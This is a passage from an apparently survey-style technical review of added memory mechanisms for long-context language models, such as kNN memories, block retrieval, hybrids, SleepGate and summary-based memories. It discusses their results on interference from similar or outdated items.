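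The stored keys also go stale during training because the weights keep changing. A memory of 65,000 tokens covers 128 segments, so its oldest keys were computed with weights 128 updates out of date, while the queries use the current weights. Scaling all queries and keys to a standard length keeps old and new keys from differing in size, though they can still differ in direction. Training with a large memory from the start sometimes gave worse results than starting with 8,192 tokens and enlarging the memory later, possibly because of staleness. The problem disappears after training, when the weights no longer change.

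### What the memory improved

The table shows perplexity on five collections of long texts for models that would see only nearby text without a memory. Each document in the code collection contains all the files of one software project, and the formal proofs are written for the proof checker Isabelle.

| Memory | Maths papers | Books | Web pages | Code | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 12.34 | 15.38 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
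| 8,192 tokens | 2.37 | 11.93 | 14.04 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 65,000 tokens | 2.31 | 11.62 | 14.04 | 1.87 | 2.06 |

These gains are far larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.01 on the maths papers. The first 8,192 tokens account for more than half of the gain in every collection. With some further training, a memory of 262,000 tokens lowered perplexity on the maths papers to 2.26. Few of those papers are longer than 262,000 tokens. When a memory was added to an ordinary model with a billion parameters, additional training equal to 4 percent of its original training closed 85 percent of the gap to a model that had the memory from the start.

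The benefit shrinks when the model can already attend to more text. On the maths papers, a memory of 65,000 tokens lowered perplexity by 0.36 with segments of 512 tokens but by only 0.16 with segments of 2,048. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much such a memory would add to a model with a window of a million tokens.

Most of the improvement came from a small fraction of tokens, mainly rare ones such as proper names, citations and function names whose first use was far back in the text. Wu and colleagues checked ten cases in the formal proofs where the model had to predict the name of a lemma, a result proved earlier. In eight, it had retrieved the body of the right lemma. They looked for examples among the tokens that gained most from the memory, so the check shows that the lookup can work as intended but not how often it does.

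### What selection does to attention shares

Suppose the relevant key scores 5 higher than every other key. Among 100,000 tokens, it gets 0.0015 of the attention. If the head retrieves 32 items and the relevant one is among them, its share is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 31) = 0.83

This calculation overstates the benefit of selection, because the other 31 items are the best matches in the whole memory, not typical ones. If the competing scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top 31 of 100,000 all score above about 3.4. A relevant key with a score of 5 then gets about 0.10 of the attention, which is still more than 100 times the 0.0009 it would get if the head attended to everything.

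As the memory grows, the highest scores among irrelevant keys rise, and these keys can eventually push the relevant key out of the top 32. Wu and colleagues suspect this happened in one maths paper, where a larger memory made the predictions of some tokens worse.

Selection doesn't filter out near-duplicates, because anything that resembles the target also matches the query. If three outdated rents in the contract match as well as the current one, the head retrieves all four. The current rent gets 0.24 of the attention and the old ones get 0.72 in total, the same three-to-one ratio as without selection. In a real example from one of the formal proofs, the model had to complete an expression about the interval from a to b, and it retrieved items from three nearly identical expressions: one with that interval, one with the interval from a − c to b − c, and one with the interval from −π to π.

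The memory also has no position encoding. This protects the model from unfamiliar distances, but it means the scores contain no direct information about which rent came last. Earlier layers may still have recorded something about order in the keys.

### Memories that mix documents

In *Focused Transformer*, Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023) describe a related difficulty they call the distraction issue. It arises when a memory holds many documents, such as all the files of a large software project. Ordinary training never requires a model to tell one document's keys from another's, so relevant and irrelevant keys can overlap. To measure this, they gave one layer of an ordinary model the preceding text of the current document along with text from other documents. With d documents in total, the current document received about 1/d of the attention on them, which is less than 2 percent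 for 64 documents.

Their remedy is to include the distraction in training. In the memory layer, each token attends to earlier text from its own document and to text from d − 1 other documents, all in the same softmax. The other documents serve as negatives, or examples of what the model should not match. This requires no extra training objective, because attention to the wrong document makes the next token harder to predict, so training lowers those scores. The system recomputes all of this text at every step, so training can correct the keys and values, and they never become outdated. The number of documents has to start small, typically at eight or fewer, or the model tends to ignore its own preceding text.

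With this training, adding more than 500,000 tokens of memory from many books raised perplexity by only 0.18. After training on web pages, the Focused Transformer reached a perplexity of 5.32 on code with 64,000 tokens of context, compared with 7.26 for the Memorizing Transformer trained on the same kind of data. But the gap was already 1.38 with 2,000 tokens, so most of it did not come from better use of a long memory. When both models were trained and tested on maths papers, their best scores were almost the same, at 2.148 and 2.164.

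A dictionary test gives stronger evidence that training can keep similar keys apart. A network with 37 million parameters learned to look up entries, each a four-symbol key and a four-symbol value, in texts of 512 tokens. It was still more than 92 percent accurate with 16 million tokens, or about 1.6 million entries, whereas an ordinary transformer failed at 16,000 tokens. However, the network had trained only on this task, and facts in real documents rarely have such uniform labels.

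Tworkowski and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, an open model, on texts of 8,000 tokens. The version with 3 billion parameters then found a hidden number in 94.5 percent of texts of 100,000 tokens and 73 percent of texts of 256,000. Three of its layers attended to the whole memory instead of retrieving only the top k entries, though the researchers found this made little difference. Because these layers skipped no entries, missed lookups can't explain the drop at 256,000 tokens, but dilution might.

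### Blocks, events and a shared index

Four later designs changed what the memory retrieves, where in the network retrieval happens, and whether the model has to be retrained. *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) introduced Landmark Attention. *Unlimiformer* (Bertsch, Alon and colleagues, 2023) adapted encoder-decoder models, which read with one half of the network and write with the other. *InfLLM* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EM-LLM, added memories to existing models without further training.

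| Design | Unit retrieved | Layers with a memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing Transformer | One token | One | Needed |
| Focused Transformer | One token | One (three in the OpenLLaMA versions) | Needed |
| Landmark Attention | Block of 50 tokens | All | Needed |
| Unlimiformer | One token | All in the writing half | Optional |
| InfLLM | Block of 128 tokens | All | None |
| EM-LLM | Passage of varying length, plus its neighbours | All | None |

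Mohtashami and Jaggi's Landmark Attention inserts a special token after every block and trains its key to represent the block. A token's share of attention is the landmark's share multiplied by the token's share within its block. If the landmark gets 0.6 and the token gets half of the attention inside the block, the token's share is 0.3. One softmax covers both the landmarks and nearby tokens, so the balance between old and recent text can change from token to token. Mohtashami and Jaggi criticize the Memorizing Transformer's fixed gate for ignoring whether the memory contains anything relevant. After fine-tuning on texts of 512 tokens, their version of LLaMA 7B could find a hidden number in texts of 32,000 tokens, while the original model failed soon after 2,048 tokens.

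Unlimiformer makes it cheap to have a memory in many layers. Each head has its own keys, so a separate index for each one would take up a lot of space. Bertsch and colleagues avoid this by regrouping the multiplication that produces a score. Let e be the vector of an input token, h the vector of the token the model is writing, and W_q and W_k the head's matrices for queries and keys:

q · k = (h W_q)(e W_k)ᵀ = (h W_q W_kᵀ) eᵀ

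The index needs to store only e, and every head applies its own matrices to h before searching. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, a million tokens take up 2 gigabytes.

In preliminary tests, the tokens that Unlimiformer retrieved held more than 99 percent of the attention. Attending only to these tokens is therefore an accurate substitute for full attention, but it could hardly have reduced dilution there, since the discarded tokens held less than 1 percent of it. Retrieving 1,000 tokens concentrates attention far less than retrieving 32.

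InfLLM keeps a window of nearby text and divides everything older into blocks. It represents each block by the four tokens that the text just after them attended to most. With Mistral 7B, it loads the 96 best-matching blocks at each step. EM-LLM replaces the fixed blocks with passages it calls events. An event begins where the model gave the actual next token an unusually low probability. EM-LLM then adjusts the boundaries so that keys within an event resemble one another, and it can also retrieve an event's neighbours in the text. Both designs assign all retrieved text the same distance from the current token.

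### Results without training

Xiao and colleagues tested InfLLM on tasks with an average length of 145,000 tokens. Mistral 7B's average score rose from 25.2 to 57.7 percent, mostly because of large gains in retrieval. Its accuracy at finding the value for one key in a long list of pairs rose from 14.8 to 96.8 percent. The same memory did not help Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on that task went from 6.2 to 5.0 percent.

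The difference probably comes from the models. Fountas and colleagues gave both Llama versions equally large memories in their tests. InfLLM scored 5 percent on the list of pairs with Llama 3 and 81 percent with Llama 3.1, which has a much longer window. Training on long texts helped in another comparison too. A version of Llama 3 with such training scored 23.2 percent by itself and 55.8 percent with InfLLM. A memory without training of its own relies on the model's existing queries and keys, so it can't find a pair if they don't distinguish it from the others.

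EM-LLM raised the result with Llama 3.1 from 81 to 90.2 percent, but scored only 4.2 percent with Llama 3. On LongBench, a broader collection of long-text tasks, it beat InfLLM by 0.2 to 1.8 points on average across five models. These small gains are somewhat inflated because the comparison uses EM-LLM's best variant for each model.

InfLLM found a hidden number every time in texts of up to about a million tokens, and EM-LLM did so in texts of up to 5 million. In the shorter tests, Llama 3 with InfLLM also found every hidden number but failed on the list of pairs. Finding a single conspicuous number is therefore poor evidence that a memory can separate similar items.

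### From one million to 100 million tokens

Searching for blocks requires less computation, but one key has to represent many tokens. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) explains why this key can only be an approximation. Ideally, a block's weight would equal the share of attention its tokens would receive if the model attended to everything. But that share depends on the rest of the text, and the network computes the key from the block alone.

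Recent designs therefore train the choice of blocks together with the rest of the model. In *Every Token Counts* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), each token attends to every retrieved block separately, and the model then combines the results in proportion to the blocks' retrieval scores. If a block helps to predict the next token, training raises its score. The paper's largest model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It was more than 90 percent accurate on most retrieval tasks with up to 16 million tokens, and performed about as well as a full-attention model on ordinary benchmarks. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026) comes from the same line of work and introduced HiLS, which held up best in the earlier comparison of attention designs.

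Smaller experiments show that these results are sensitive to training. On a harder needle test, the score of a full-attention model with about 500 million parameters fell from 89 percent at 4,000 tokens to zero at a million. A model that retrieved blocks and began training by copying texts scored 93 percent at a million tokens. The same kind of model, when its training began differently, had lower perplexity on books but scored only 66 percent on the needle test. The training data for all three models included a small share of artificial retrieval tasks like those in the test, so these scores may not carry over to ordinary documents.

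In *MSA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the largest memory so far. Their system selects whole documents in the later half of the layers, because they found that earlier layers do not represent meaning well enough for the search. As in the experiments by Gollapudi and colleagues, position numbers restart in every document. The model was trained on texts of 64,000 tokens, and its performance on questions from MS MARCO fell by less than 9 percent as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens.

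That decline is small compared with the results of Gollapudi and colleagues, whose retrievers mostly failed on MS MARCO at about a million tokens. But their test required the code of one particular document, whereas a system that only has to answer the question may succeed with any document that contains the answer. MSA also saves space by averaging the keys and values in each chunk of text, so it is not a pure kNN memory and may lose some detail even when it selects the right document.

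### Search, storage and speed

A kNN memory still grows with the text. For the model in *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), the keys and values of a million tokens take up 137 GiB, too much to fit on one high-end processor alongside the model. The system stores them in the computer's main memory and keeps a much smaller set of summaries on the processor. At each step, it fetches the exact keys and values of at most 4,096 tokens per head and layer. With a million tokens stored, generating each new token takes 19.8 milliseconds, or 8.35 milliseconds if part of the input is also kept on the processor.

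InfLLM moves old text off the processor in the same way. It needed 26 gigabytes of processor memory, compared with 77 for a full-attention model, and took about a third less time.

The search takes time too. Adding a memory of 65,000 tokens to the Memorizing Transformer tripled the length of a training step, from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. *MemOnce* (2026) searches once for all layers and takes 64 milliseconds, less than a twelfth of the time taken by an earlier system that searches in each layer. But a later layer can't correct a poor first choice, even though it may have formed a better query.

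### Missed items and questions about the whole text

Large memories usually rely on approximate search, which finds most of the best matches without comparing the query with every key. The Memorizing Transformer's search returned about 90 percent of the 32 best matches. If misses were independent, a search for five needed items would return all five only 59 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found that cruder searches did not noticeably harm the model, but they judged this by how well it predicted tokens on average. Since only a few tokens benefit from the memory, that average could hide many failed lookups. The dictionary test with 16 million tokens used exact search, which Tworkowski and colleagues say would not be practical for large memories.

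Questions that depend on most of the text remain hard even with a perfect search, as they do for sparse attention. Eight heads that retrieve 32 items each can read at most 256 from memory per token.

Summaries are a milder case, because the model can look up different passages as it writes. While summarizing books averaging 143,000 tokens, Unlimiformer retrieved between 44 and 65 percent of the input tokens at least once. Adding it to BART, a small model from 2019, without retraining raised the proportion of important names that appeared in the summaries from 10.0 to 21.9 percent. The usual measure of word overlap with a human summary fell slightly, from 36.4 to 35.5, although BART alone had read only the first 1,024 tokens of each book. InfLLM did not improve Mistral 7B's summaries, which scored 25.9 without the memory and 25.8 with it on the measure InfLLM's developers used.

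## Whether added memories reduce interference

An added memory can raise a score for reasons unrelated to interference. It may let a model use text that would otherwise not fit, or come with extra training on the task. A fair test would vary only the number of similar items, with and without the memory, and keep the model, its training and the text length the same. In the contract, outdated rents would replace neutral clauses one by one while the total stayed at 100,000 tokens. If the memory reduces interference, accuracy should fall more slowly with it than without it.

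Several studies meet some of these conditions. Wang and Sun varied the number of old values per key, but this also lengthened their streams, and none of their models had an added memory. Guo and colleagues replaced old values with neutral text, but also tested no models with an added memory. Rodkin and colleagues compared memories on keys whose values kept changing, but only in tiny networks trained on that task alone. The best-controlled comparisons with larger models measure the related ability to recall many different pairs.

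### Recalling many pairs

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on the tokens' distance, not their content. One of these, RWKV, can run as a recurrent network with a fixed-size state.

To find where the designs differed, the researchers picked tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the same text, such as the second "Rice" in a passage about Tim Rice. They left out pairs common in the training data. The table shows perplexity for models with 125 to 169 million parameters.

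| Design | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |

Recall tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between attention and the other designs. On the remaining tokens, Hyena and RWKV did slightly better than attention. But an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

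Earlier artificial tests did not reveal this gap because they required models to recall only one pair per text and used few distinct symbols. When Arora and colleagues tested recall of more pairs from the same text, RWKV's performance dropped sharply in models with up to 7 billion parameters, while attention's stayed steady. They also prove that a gated convolution needs longer vectors as the text grows, whereas attention does not. This resembles the limit on a matrix memory, where the length of the keys determines how many pairs it can separate. However, each key in this test has only one value, so the results show how well a memory keeps different items apart, but not whether it can pick the current rent from among the old ones.

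Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, calculate how much a fixed-size state can copy exactly. A state of b bits can take 2^b different forms, so it can tell apart at most 2^b texts. For a random text of L tokens from a vocabulary of D,

chance of an exact copy < 2^b / D^L

A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at most about 2,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token beyond that limit divides the chance of recalling the whole sequence correctly by 50,000.

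Real models fail well before their memory is full. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. Yet a string of 1,000 random letters contains only about 4,700 bits, which would fit in 150 32-bit numbers. Mamba had evidently not learned a way to store text that worked for longer strings.

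The researchers also gave trained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia, a family of transformers, did far better than Mamba models of similar size, although Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text. A longer phone book adds both similar entries and more text, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't test conflicting entries, because no one in the phone book has two numbers.

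Duplicates also cause errors in transformers. The transformers copied a string by matching the last few tokens to the same sequence earlier in the string and writing the token that followed it. When a string contained a long enough repeated sequence, the lookup had two matches and copying failed. Storing every item exactly removes crosstalk, but it doesn't determine which of two identical keys a model should use.

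### Hybrids and lookups in unchanged models

Models with fixed-size memories regain most of their lost recall when a minority of their layers use full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports RULER recall scores of about 0.10 to 0.35 for models with only fixed-size memories and 0.42 for full attention. Most designs roughly matched or exceeded the full-attention score when one layer in four used full attention. Adding these layers made little difference to language modelling, so tests of word prediction would not have revealed the poor recall.

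Arora and colleagues added sparse attention to a convolution model and closed 97.4 percent of the gap they had measured. Their simplest version applied this attention only to repeated word pairs, which they had also used to identify recall tokens. The result confirms what the convolutions lacked, but it is weaker evidence about text in which the second mention uses different words. Which layers keep full attention matters as well as how many do. According to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), performance may suffer if developers replace full attention in a critical layer.

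These results don't show how much a hybrid's fixed-size memory contributes compared with its full-attention layers. Training can at least make a model use its memory. In *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how much nearby text the model could attend to during training, so it could not always rely on that text. This improved results on both short- and long-context tasks.

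Adding a lookup memory to a model without changing its weights gives a cleaner comparison. The system in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) keeps the last 8,192 tokens in place and stores all older keys and values exactly. On RULER, the memory roughly preserved Llama 3.1 8B's score at 128,000 tokens (70.8, compared with 69.9 with full attention) but lowered Mistral 7B's score at 32,000 tokens (67.8, compared with 75.5 without it).

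Mistral struggled with questions that required two lookups because it often failed at the first. With either the memory or full attention, the model also had difficulty finding a distant item from a description unless it first wrote the item's name, so when asked about "the sum due each month", it might miss a distant clause about "rent". The scores are averages over 13 tasks, so they don't show how adding competing items affects either version.

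### Near-misses among 326 million tokens

In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval from a much larger collection of 160,280 documents from existing benchmarks. Many documents nearly answer one of the 483 questions but have the wrong name, year or amount. A language model checked the closest candidates for each question, and the researchers discarded questions with contradictory evidence.

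The study tests retrieving evidence separately from answering with it. To test retrieval, it had retrievers pick ten documents per question. The table shows results for the strongest retriever, which compares vectors, and for BM25, a standard keyword search. The middle column gives the average share of the needed documents that the vector retriever found. The last two columns cover only questions that need several documents and show how often a retriever found all of them.

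| Tokens in the collection | Needed documents found (vectors) | All found (vectors) | All found (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 93.0% | 80.0% | 35.8% |
| 512,000 | 92.8% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| 30 million | 83.1% | 58.5% | 11.6% |
| 326 million | 68.2% | 30.4% | 3.0% |

Finding every document gets much harder as collections grow, perhaps only because each document is harder to find. At each size, the third column is close to the cube of the second, as it would be if a typical question needed three documents and the retriever found each one independently. Reordering the candidates with a second model raised the last figure for vectors from 30.4 to 40.0 percent, but lowered the corresponding figure for the smallest collections from 80.0 to 77.0 percent.

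In the second part, language models read the whole collection, up to a million tokens, and another model graded their answers from 0 to 5. Between 64,000 and a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 3.55 to 3.28, Grok 4.1 Fast's from 3.45 to 3.01, and Kimi Linear's from 3.42 to 3.22. Kimi Linear, whose memory is mostly fixed in size, had the smallest decline, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to its memory.

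Lin and colleagues conclude that telling similar documents apart is the main difficulty, more than length itself. One step in the table supports this conclusion, because growing the collection from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens mostly added documents on other subjects, and the retriever hardly got worse. Beyond 512,000 tokens, similar documents and unrelated text increased together, so the steep decline can't be attributed to either. The study also tested finding with retrievers and answering with language models, so it can't show how often a single system finds the right document and still gives the wrong answer.

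### A memory that learns to forget

Xie designed a system, SleepGate, specifically to reduce interference from outdated values. The idea comes from research suggesting that sleep weakens some memories and protects others. SleepGate works on a transformer's KV cache. A small network marks an entry as outdated when a later one seems to concern the same thing. A second network, the gate, gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, which changes its attention score s:

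new score = s + 5 ln r

This multiplies the entry's exponential by r⁵. An entry with r = 0.5 keeps about 3 percent of its weight relative to one with r = 1, and an entry with r = 0.01 keeps almost none.

The study presents results as well as a proposal, but the transformer has only 793,000 parameters and processes artificial tokens. In each sequence, one key is assigned a series of values, and the model must then output the latest one. The table shows accuracy in percent over 200 sequences for each number of values.

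| System | 1 value | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepGate | 82.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 73.5 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary KV cache | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

This experiment comes close to the fair test in one respect, since even the longest sequences are short and length should matter little. But the comparison fails because the ordinary transformer apparently never learned the task. It answers only 8 percent of the questions correctly even with a single value, when there is nothing to interfere. SleepGate had additional training aimed at giving the right answer, including labels that identified outdated entries, so its advantage may come largely from that training.

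By 30 values, 62 percent of SleepGate's answers were outdated, although its training had included sequences of that length. Xie partly attributes this to many weakened entries together outweighing the current one. If all the entries' original scores were equal, 29 old entries would together have about three billionths of the current entry's weight at r = 0.01, but about 0.9 times its weight at r = 0.5. The gate must therefore have failed to give many old entries low values of r. Xie's other explanation, that the first network can't distinguish so many near-identical entries, fits better. It also undermines Xie's proof that the method limits interference, because the proof assumes that the gate catches outdated entries equally reliably however many there are.

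Guo and colleagues provide better evidence that suppressing old values can work, but they specified which value was current, whereas SleepGate has to infer it.

### Memories kept as text

A system can also store its memory as ordinary text and keep only a short extract in the context. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On six collections of multi-step tasks, it compared keeping the full history with having the model summarize the history whenever it reached a limit of between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Opus's scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points and Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4.

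These small differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because many histories were short. Sol's largest gain came on software repairs with a limit of 36,000 tokens, where more than half of the tasks never needed a summary. Summarizing after every action is a harder test. On the same repairs, Opus went from 70.0 percent with its full history to 70.2 percent with these summaries, while Sol dropped from 84.4 to 82.4.

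Both models lost accuracy at every limit on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. A summary may drop a fact that turns out to be needed later. Open models were less consistent. Under the tightest limit, Qwen3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent on software repairs, mainly because its wordy steps left little room for progress between summaries.

Belcak and colleagues stored long documents in files, and the model searched the files for keywords and read short passages around the matches. The table compares this method with giving the model the full input.

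| Test | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (several long documents) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Counting-Stars (all numbers correct) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
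| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

Some of the gains have a simple explanation, because the RULER inputs had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens and Opus's window holds only 200,000. Sol's low score with the full input is puzzling, because Yen and colleagues found its recall almost perfect at 512,000 tokens on tasks that included some from RULER.

Searching also gave the models more chance to work through a question. On LOONG, Opus wrote at least 5.2 million tokens when searching and 0.3 million when reading everything at once. On LongBench v2, where it wrote about the same amount either way, its score barely changed. The extra writing may explain some of the gains that seem to come from short contexts.

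Counting-Stars is the most directly relevant to interference. Half of its task types include wrong counts that the text later corrects, so the model has to report the corrected count instead of the earlier one. Searching helped both models, but the published score combines these questions with simpler ones, and the study never varied the number of wrong counts.

If a summary records only that the rent is now $1,020, the three old amounts can no longer interfere. But the model has to choose the right amount when it writes the summary, and a mistake there affects everything that follows. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries tend to overemphasize whatever the history repeats. The best summaries kept the task almost word for word, along with the current plan and the facts needed for the remaining work.

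The timing of summaries matters too. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Cabral, 2026) compared automatic summaries with letting the model decide when to summarize and what to include. With a 32,000-token limit, GPT-6.1's score on a document research test rose from 21 to 56 percent when it made these decisions itself. Models varied widely in how often they used this option and how much they cut.

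No summary of fixed length can keep everything. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and must later report one particular toss. After enough tosses, a fixed-length summary will have lost some of the results. They solve this by saving the full record and letting the agent search it.

Codex follows the same approach by giving GPT-6 Astra notes and a way to search earlier context windows. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default, but its announcement includes no test of how much it helps.

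When items are similar, searchable text has an advantage over attention because it can make their order explicit. A search for "rent" can return all four clauses with their line numbers, and a short command can show only the last match. But the last match may not be the clause in force, since it might be a proposal that nobody signed. A keyword search can also miss an amendment that refers only to "the monthly sum due under section 4".

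### What each kind of memory addresses

The table compares the main types of added memory. Its last column is mostly inferred from how the memories work, because few experiments have tested them with increasing numbers of competing items.

| Memory | Keeps | Loses | Dilution | Position effects | Similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size associative memory | A blend of earlier items | Exact details and overwritten values | Avoided, but crosstalk takes its place | Old items may fade | Can replace a value under the same key, but confuses similar keys |
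| Hybrid with some full attention | The blend, plus exact items in some layers | Exact access in the other layers | Remains in the full-attention layers | Depend on those layers | No clear evidence of a benefit |
| kNN memory | Individual keys and values | Items the search misses | Reduced | Often reduced by ignoring or shortening distances | Little help, because rivals also match the query |
| SleepGate | The cache, with outdated items weakened | Easy access to old values | Reduced for outdated items only | Not addressed | Worked for up to about ten values in a tiny model |
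| Summary | What the model judged relevant | Everything else | Reduced by shortening the text | Reduced by shortening the text | Helps if the summary keeps only the right item |
| Notes and searchable text | The full record, outside the context | Passages the search misses | Reduced by reading only extracts | Reduced by reading only extracts | Shows their order, but the model must still choose |

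Researchers could run much of the missing test with existing tools. They could give one model the same stream of updates with a full cache, with a kNN memory, and with notes and search. To vary interference without changing the length, they could replace old values of the tested keys with updates to unrelated keys. Testing fixed-size memories would require training matched models from scratch, as Arora and colleagues did.

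A test of added memories should ask for original values as well as current ones. In all 39 models that Chattaraj and Raj tested, old values disrupted recall of new ones more than new values disrupted recall of old ones. They leave open whether the architecture or the training causes this. A memory that overwrites old values should show the opposite pattern, because it loses the original values. Users might not notice either failure, since more than 97 percent of the wrong answers in that study showed no sign of uncertainty.
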